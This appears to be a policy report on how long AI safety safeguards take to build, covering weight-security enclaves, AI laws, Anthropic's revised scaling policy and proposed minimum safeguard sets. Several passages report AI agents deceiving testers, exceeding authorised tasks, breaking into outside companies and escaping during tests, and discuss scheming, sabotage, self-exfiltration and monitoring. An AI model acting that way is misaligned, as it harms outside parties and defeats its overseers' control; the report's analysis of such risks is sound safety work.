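This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the computers that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined areas outside the enclaves.

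A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is the last line of defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights fill 5 terabytes and that the limit is 400 kilobytes a second. Even an intruder who had the whole connection to himself would need

(5 × 10¹²) / (4 × 10⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days, to copy them. This works because weights are enormous and text is small. The same connection could carry the output of 1,000 AI agents that each write 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, at roughly four bytes a token. But a company with 10,000 such agents would need ten times the capacity, and the theft would then take only two weeks.

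Automated research therefore makes it harder to keep the limit on data leaving the enclave, which is meant to protect that research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send out less data, such as keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only its conclusions. They have not yet settled on a number for the limit. People would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

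The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, normally without windows, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The draft bans wireless devices, and every entrance has two interlocking doors to keep anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. A capable spy can reconstruct secrets from a working computer's faint emissions, so the racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

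Under the draft, AI chips must protect the weights even from the host computer that normally feeds them data. The chip itself must control what the host can read, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Existing products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are generally not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access.

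Staff fall into five sensitivity levels based on what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. Only those at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service, because a private company cannot investigate people as a government can.

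Even a perfect implementation would leave some gaps. The first draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned AI, although many of its defences against spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Isolation also protects the research ideas behind a model less than it protects the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away.

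### Why nobody can add SL5 at the last minute

Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description of the project, gave a target of three to six months. The six-month target applies only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff already exist. Without them, a company that decided it needed SL5 would have to start several processes that each take years.

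Chip security features are the clearest example of a safety measure that needs an early start. Engineers must design them in before "tapeout", the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. A developer that wants these features has to persuade the manufacturer before then. If it asks later, it must wait for another generation of chips to get them, however much it is willing to pay. A possible workaround is to restrict the chips to combinations of operations that someone has checked cannot leak data, but this makes the software harder to build.

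Buildings are somewhat easier to change later. A company can add new locks and guards to an existing data centre, but continuous shielding and filtered power are much easier to install during construction. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option. Companies are building data centres at record speed, so every year without a security standard adds more buildings that will be awkward to convert.

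In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that vetting staff through US clearance procedures takes too long for AI companies, and that many technical staff, including some in hard-to-fill positions, are not US citizens. She also thought there was no time to move the hardware supply chain to the United States. She proposed compensating with other controls, such as requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation.

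Some of the remaining work is research, which has no reliable schedule. The draft requires companies to screen all data from outside for hidden instructions or poisoned examples meant to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that no current detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Ladish, citing RAND's preliminary work, said some of the research for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he hoped someone would prove this wrong.

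The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published a plan for a two-to-three-year US government effort to protect AI systems. It estimates that if national security came to depend on protecting these systems tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. The plan starts with a feasibility study and small secure facilities that can run models but not train them. These facilities could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars.

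The target of 2028 or 2029 would be too late if Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding proved right. The SL5 Task Force itself thinks automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 on the present path.

### Laws

A bill can pass quickly and still take a long time to change what companies do. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, is among the fastest examples. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took 23 months if counted from February 2024, when Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that was vetoed.

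New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, took longer. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is about 22 months after its introduction, and more than half of that time comes after the signature. Companies use such a grace period to write their procedures, and the state uses it to set up an office to receive their reports.

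Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026 and it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The earliest possible audit is therefore about a year and a half after the signing. Anthropic has promised to issue risk reports every three to six months, so it could publish three to six of them in that time.

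The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

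The Act leaves much of the detail to other documents, which also take time to write. For the most capable models, the details are in a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which took nine months. The code came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

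The United States has no comparable federal law. If Congress passed one, an agency would probably have to turn it into detailed rules, which means drafting a proposal, estimating its costs, inviting public comments and answering them. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules made this way and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. Compulsory waiting periods usually account for only a few months of this. Analysis, internal review, changes of political priority and preparing for lawsuits take up most of the time.

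Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would shorten these timetables by making the need for action obvious. In its February 2026 policy, it admitted that this had not happened and called government engagement a long-term project that does not advance by itself as models improve.

### What more money or staff would change

The table lists the measures in rough order. The first lead time is an estimate, the one for SL5 is a target, and the others come from the dates above.

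| Measure | Lead time | What takes the time | Would more money or staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting who may use a model | Days | A decision by management | No need |
| Embedded evaluators at one company | 1 month from promise to start | Permission and finding the evaluators | Yes, especially for covering more companies |
| Outside review of a risk report | 1 to 3 months | Expert reading, questions, redactions | Partly |
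| In-house method for finding holes in weapons filters | 8 months | Engineering | Yes |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | 9 months | Negotiation | Hardly |
| California's SB 53 | 12 months | Legislation | No |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | At least 17 months from signature | Grace period, preparing for audits | Partly |
| ASL-3 safeguards | 20 months from policy to use | Engineering of filters and security | Yes |
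| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | Legislation, grace period | No |
| The option of SL5 | 2 to 4 years from the 2026 draft | Construction, chip design, vetting, research | Partly, if spent early |
| A US federal rule | About 4 years on average | Analysis, consultation, review | Partly |
| Duties for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | 4 years 4 months from proposal | Legislation, grace period | No |
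| Reliable detection of poisoned data | Unknown | Research | Uncertain |

Why money helps in some rows more than in others becomes clearer if a lead time has two parts. Let *W* be the months of work that people can share out among themselves, and *F* the months that have to pass however many people there are. With *k* times the staff, and ignoring the time it takes to train them,

*L* = *F* + *W*/*k*.

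Suppose a project takes 24 months, of which 16 are work that more staff can speed up (*W*) and 8 are fixed (*F*). Doubling the staff cuts the total to 16 months and quadrupling it cuts the total to 12, but the project can't take less than 8 months however much is spent. The time needed to write filters is mostly *W*. The wait for a chip that is already in production, or for a law with a set start date, is almost entirely *F*.

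Laboratory trials also have a large *F*. A bigger budget could pay for several at once, each with a different model or task, but participants would still need weeks to do the laboratory work. It would help more to have the laboratory, approvals and volunteers ready before the next model appears, so that only the experiment itself remains. Advance preparation also helps evaluators start sooner. METR could start quickly at Anthropic because the two organisations already knew how to work together.

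Money for SL5 has more effect the earlier it is spent. A large order can influence the design of a chip that will ship in three years, but not one that ships next month. Funding could also bring forward research that nobody is doing. IAPS lists protection against electromagnetic eavesdropping and hardware tampering among the neglected subjects. Paying for more researchers makes a breakthrough more likely, but its timing remains uncertain.

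Companies may not be willing to spend the money. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. IFP argues that the market will not produce enough security by itself, because a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals, while other people would bear much of the harm from stolen weights. Anthropic's experience so far fits this argument. It put ASL-3 in place on its own at what it considers a reasonable cost, but warns that one company may be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place unless others do the same. The lead time for those safeguards therefore includes the time it takes to reach an agreement as well as the time it takes to build them.

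## What have AI companies done when their safeguards were not ready?

When a model is ready before its safeguards, the company can hold the model back, go ahead without the safeguards, or change the rule that required it to wait. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have done all three. The longest record comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published policy of its kind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the think tank GovAI.

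### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It concerned catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It described ASL-2, for the models Anthropic then had, and ASL-3, for more dangerous ones, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them.

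In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. In terms of the timing condition, Anthropic would delay *T*, at least for its own models, if *L* proved too long.

Anthropic hoped the promise would make its staff finish safeguards on time and lead competitors to promise the same. It also expected governments and rivals to take the danger more seriously once a model crossed a threshold, and to help with safeguards that were too demanding for one company. Anthropic later recounted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded within months by adopting broadly similar policies.

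The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards an imminent catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

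Many people took the promise as firm anyway, and Anthropic's staff encouraged them. Mowshowitz collected some of the exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause. By April 2026 the market's probability was about 0%.

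Anthropic had meanwhile been revising its policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, having finished one round three days late. It also dropped the requirement that its tests leave a sixfold margin before a threshold, because it could not measure such a margin reliably. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Hubinger had cited that promise as evidence that the policy would constrain the company. Seven weeks after dropping it, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3.

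### Switching on ASL-3 early

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company did not know whether the model had reached the weapons threshold that called for ASL-3.

Anthropic decided to prepare its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had the model's test results. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company prepared early because it wanted the safeguards working before it needed them and expected to need time to fix their faults. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet on the weapons tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic could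 no longer rule out the danger, so it switched the safeguards on and kept testing. It reserved the right to switch them off if the model turned out to be safe enough without them.

The main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and the main model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted them to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. It worried less about someone extracting a single fact, such as the formula for sarin, because making a weapon involves many difficult steps.

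Since no filter is perfect, Anthropic added slower monitoring to detect successful jailbreaks afterwards, paid outsiders to find new ones and hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them. It aimed to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, an early version of the limit proposed for SL5.

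Anthropic said the filters added a "moderate compute overhead" and blocked some harmless questions by mistake. These are small drawbacks for a safeguard against biological weapons, which helps explain why the company could act on a suspicion.

One change is harder to judge. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the weapons danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a standard to correct it or because it was about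 to miss it, and Anthropic made this change shortly before it had to meet the standard.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The next threshold concerned automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

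Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, the doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic later said it had met in November. Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause. Anthropic had announced no pause in the 29 months the promise was in force.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous, as with the biology tests, so crossing one did not persuade anyone else to act. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Third, some safeguards for later levels, such as SL5 security, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

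Anthropic's argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Because it could arise, the company divided its measures into those it would take alone and those it recommends to the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but moved stronger security, at about SL4, into the recommendations. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

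Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise, but he had written the Carnegie Endowment paper that made the case for if-then commitments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky defends the new version on the grounds that nobody knew enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. Karnofsky has written down when he would favour pausing alone. But he does not think being unable to prevent the theft of weights should stop Anthropic, even once AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. He also stresses how much work ASL-3 took, and thinks sufficient regulation unlikely.

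Another argument is that companies would report more honestly if crossing a threshold did not require a costly safeguard or a pause, because they would have less reason to decide that their models had not crossed it. This is probably true, but it counts against any if-then commitment in which a company judges its own models. Having an outsider judge the models would also fix the problem, without removing the pause.

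Karnofsky's argument about limited knowledge has a similar gap. Nobody in 2023 could have specified the right security controls for 2026, and a policy full of such details was bound to become outdated. But a promise to stop when risks are unacceptable requires much less foresight.

### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later came to view it more favorably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny, and pausing would have shown that the company believed its own warnings. They doubt that a risk report would have the same effect, even one that called the danger unacceptable while defending the release. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. They argue that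 if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation.

Even so, they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they already doubted Anthropic would keep. They like the risk reports because these cover models in internal use and explain why the company went ahead. They also welcome a new commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable. But they object that in the reports Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest easy additions, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

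Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly ignoring the old rule, but he still considers the change a broken promise. People had relied on that promise, and he thinks breaking it has made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He now reads the policy as a statement of what Anthropic intends to do.

Criticism grew after Anthropic said it had met the new threshold for automated AI research. Eight days later, on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause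 promise. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current when the policy page was updated on 2 December 2026. This version contains two firm promises to delay, both for models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them.

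Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI released a rival to Anthropic's best model in the same month that Anthropic met the threshold, so clear evidence of a safe lead would have been hard to find.

Meeting the threshold did bring Anthropic other duties. It has to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all its important AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and submit any heavily redacted risk report to outside review. These measures are useful, but a company can do all of them while training its next model. The recommendations for the whole industry go further and call for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

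Anthropic has also kept changing the threshold itself. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not just in researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and both changes are defensible as clarifications, but they also show how much a company can change what a threshold means without renaming it.

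### Models held back in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had abandoned the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception than before and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a month or two longer than planned for an upgrade. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

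At the end of November Anthropic announced a pause of its own. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse filters. The filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic kept selling its existing models. It had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause and the staff restrictions are separate from the six-week delay in training its next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

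Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping its filters at least as strong as the first ones from 2025. The release pause holds new models to a higher standard than the policy requires. In the same essay, Amodei called pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently considers holding back particular models different.

### Safeguards inside the companies

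Withholding a model from release does not address the risks from a company's own staff and agents already using it. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside AI companies have often had little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). The day before, Chan had published a paper on how automated research could speed up AI development, with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a founder of Anthropic. The paper concerns a future risk, so the claims about present practice rest on what Chan and a colleague told reporters, and Chan did not cite a specific case.

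OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring it did have failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic acknowledged that its models were running without the public versions' filters and monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

It makes sense to remove some safeguards for a test, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent the test from measuring how good the model is at hacking. But this doesn't justify removing the monitoring, because monitoring the model without blocking its actions doesn't change the result. Anthropic had already written in October 2024 that internal use and safety testing under ASL-3 would require access controls and monitoring in place of the full public safeguards.

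Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal use, automated monitoring that mostly checks activity after it happens, and some controls that block actions. Its argument for safety relies heavily on the model's character. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and has gone unnoticed. If they did, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

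### When companies waited

| Date | What was not ready | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Evidence that Opus 4 was below the weapons threshold | Anthropic switched on ASL-3, having narrowed its security requirement |
| February 2026 | Evidence about automated research, and security against states | Anthropic raised the threshold and dropped the promise to pause |
| By July 2026 | Safeguards during internal tests | OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests without them |
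| September 2026 | The alignment of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| November 2026 | Filters for more capable models | Anthropic paused general releases |

The expected length of the wait seems to explain most of the difference. Better filters and another round of alignment training take weeks or months, and a company can do the work itself. Security against the best state spies takes years and probably needs government help. A developer loses some sales if it waits two months, but may no longer be a frontier developer if it waits three years. Safeguards for the most dangerous models, where a promise to wait would matter most, have the longest lead times, so companies have been least willing to wait for them.

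Releases are also more visible than internal tests. Customers and journalists notice when an expected model doesn't appear or a released one misbehaves, but nobody outside a company can see that an internal test is running without a monitor until the model attacks someone else's computers. OpenAI paused training after another escape in September, its second such pause in three months, but both pauses followed an incident.

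Published thresholds had less influence than one might expect. Neither company said it made its autumn delays because a model had crossed a threshold. Both delays came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, which fits the view, which Mowshowitz attributes to Karnofsky, that nobody will be willing to slow down until there is a crisis. The delays could also reflect commercial caution, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid a scandal. These explanations are hard to separate because there are so few cases and companies choose which delays to announce.

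The release pause may be a better test. In April Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In early December the pause had not yet lasted long enough to meet that condition.

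## Which measures have been proposed as the minimum?

A minimum set is the smallest group of safeguards that is worth having on its own and can be ready by a given date. Several researchers have proposed one, usually assuming that AI will be able to do a top AI researcher's job within a few years. Anthropic's policy and a White House agreement also contain short lists of measures that companies are supposed to take soon. The lists differ because they address different dangers and rely on different people to do the work.

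### A plan for a company that will wait three months

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagined a company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and promised to follow his advice if it caused a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that safety research would improve existing tools but produce no breakthroughs, and that there would be no major new laws or treaties.

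He set two minimum conditions. First, the company must protect its model weights at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or it could copy itself to outside computers. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research, say by ten times, must not be successfully scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while pursuing hidden goals. The company would use this AI to work out how to make later models safe, so a scheming one could undermine everything built on its work.

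Hobbhahn sorted the measures for meeting these conditions into two layers. The first contains the ones he thought no plan could do without:

- **Readable reasoning.** Models should reason in language that people can follow and that reflects the real causes of their actions, since this makes bad intentions much easier to spot. Hobbhahn would accept twice the running cost for ordinary uses and five times for high-stakes ones.
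- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors should check both reasoning and actions, above all those of AI agents working inside the company. He considered this cheap and neglected.
- **Control.** The company should be able to contain a model that is scheming, in case its reasoning stops being readable.
- **Research on scheming.** People need to know when it arises and whether training removes it or merely hides it.
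- **Tests.** These show whether the monitoring and control work.
- **Security.** Hobbhahn doubted that a company could do everything RAND recommends for SL5 within two or three years, so it would have to choose.

The second layer contains better training methods, longer-term research, openness about safety plans and a safety-first culture. Hobbhahn ranked longer-term research lower because it might not produce results in time. Openness would let outsiders find mistakes in a plan. Culture matters because a few hurried decisions could determine the outcome, but he thought there was too little time to build the culture he wanted. A company might instead have to restrict what most of its employees can do.

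Hobbhahn acknowledged weaknesses in his list. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. He had also not shown that the safeguards would fail independently, and several safeguards that miss the same problems protect little better than one.

A reader objected that some items were not strictly necessary, since readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed, and explained that he had meant that leaving out an item would make the risk higher than humanity should accept, even if catastrophe remained far from certain.

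### A longer checklist from inside Anthropic

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is an earlier and much longer list. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described what a company like Anthropic would need to do if AI that could fill any remote job arrived this decade, with business and politics largely unchanged. He listed 19 goals for the period before such AI exists and six for the period just after. He listed none for the time when AI is far more capable than people, because he expected the company to have made its most important decisions by then.

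The first item on the list is staying close to the frontier, because Bowman thought the company could do little useful safety work without access to the most capable models. The next is alignment, which means making models pursue the goals people intend. Alignment has to be good enough for AI to do useful research but need not be perfect, because people would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. Safeguards outside the model should prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

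Much of the rest concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowman wanted the company to prepare these and develop the tests and science to support them, and he wanted widely trusted outside bodies to judge them. He also wanted better defences for critical infrastructure, because some developers will be careless, and preparations for a pause, because an unplanned one could ruin the company. He included a small programme on the welfare of AI systems because he thought a company that left the question until later would probably find no defensible answer.

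Bowman proposed a useful test for safety policies. If another company adopted the policy and put someone in charge of it who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense, a good policy would still keep the company safe, or at least make its failure obvious. Anthropic's current policy would probably do badly, because it leaves so many judgements to the company.

One commenter on the checklist objected to its timing. Bowman wanted security against all but the most sophisticated state attackers before AI could do a researcher's job, and security against the most sophisticated ones only in the following period. The commenter argued that a model that makes AI research more than five times faster would already be a top-priority target for theft, so the stronger security is needed from the start. Bowman put it later because he considered the lower level roughly the most that a company could manage without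 badly disrupting its research.

### A plan for an imaginary company called Magma

Josh Clymer, of the research organisation Redwood Research, wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) for a fictional developer, "Magma", that was within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. Magma cares only about preventing AI systems, or people who control them, from overpowering democratic governments. Clymer expected companies to be able to automate AI research within three years.

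His first recommendation is that Magma should develop AI about as fast as it can, and give up less than about 5% of its speed for safety. Clymer reasoned that early models pose little extreme danger, and that slowing down alone would not make rivals slow down. A company at the front would also have better models to study, more money and more influence. It should spend most of its safety budget on preparing for later dangers, in this order:

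1. **Raising awareness.** Magma should publish evidence of misalignment and say plainly how bad things could get, so that other developers and governments have a reason to act.
2. **Getting ready to use AI for safety research.** If AI made this research ten times faster for eight months, Magma would get 80 months of progress, or more than six years. Much of that would go to waste if nobody had worked out how to check the results.
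3. **Preparing extreme security.** Some measures, such as protections built into chips, take years. Clymer also wanted research on adding strong security quickly to existing systems, because the political will might appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

Clymer favoured security measures that other companies could copy, since a thief will pick the developer with the weakest protection. He gave less priority to preparing society's defences against dangerous AI, arguing that these defences will need AI about as capable as the attackers'.

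The advice to go fast applies only until AI makes software research more than three times faster, which Clymer guessed would speed up AI progress as a whole by about 1.5 times. METR's findings imply about 1.7 times for Anthropic, so a company in that position has probably reached this point. Magma should then try to agree a long pause with its competitors, if one seems possible. If not, a company among the leaders should continue until it can hand its research to trustworthy AI, while a company far behind should stop competing and spend its remaining resources on safety and advocacy. Clymer held these last two views weakly.

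### Four safeguards for automated research

The most compact proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), reports what 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. Its authors include researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China as well as at Western organisations, so the list reflects the views of safety researchers from more than one country.

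One proposal is to have two safeguards in place by the time AI agents do most of an AI company's research and engineering. First, people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. This guards against sabotage, for example by an AI agent that falsifies the results of a safety experiment. Second, the company should be able to detect and shut down agents that seriously misuse its computers, for instance by starting an unapproved training run.

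The other two safeguards are for a more extreme situation, which may never arise. In that situation, AI agents with little human help and limited computing power could improve quickly, say within a year, until they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about any catastrophic risk that emerges, including from models in internal use. Otherwise, officials who test only models about to go on sale would find out too late. Developers should also have security that stops well-resourced attackers, disloyal employees and the AI systems themselves from taking the software, because a stolen model could keep improving.

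The deadline for the first pair may already have passed. Clymer and colleagues count agents as doing most of the research when losing them would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, losing half the staff halves it, so a company crosses the threshold once agents more than double its output. Anthropic's staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up, and even if the true figure were several times smaller, the company would still have crossed the threshold.

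Clymer and colleagues said their thresholds were for communication and should not trigger action, because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Two years after their paper's publication is April 2027.

### What Anthropic does whatever its rivals do

Anthropic's policy lists the measures the company plans to take on its own in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. The first column works as a minimum set, and it is shorter than the second for most of the dangers listed.

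The two columns are nearly the same for known chemical and biological weapons. They differ more for a model that could replace one of the few specialists able to design a new weapon. In that case, Anthropic would extend protections about as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on how to detect such threats, but SL4 security appears only in the industry column.

Anthropic promises that if it relies heavily on AI systems that could sabotage its work, its risk reports will describe how those systems behave, how it monitors them and what risk remains. For the industry as a whole, it calls for a strong argument that such systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

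The gap between Anthropic's plan and the industry recommendation is widest for automated AI research. Anthropic's plan includes the central logs described earlier, which may reveal an abuse of power but do not prevent one. The industry recommendation is that even a company's chief executive should be unable to use its models to cause a catastrophe.

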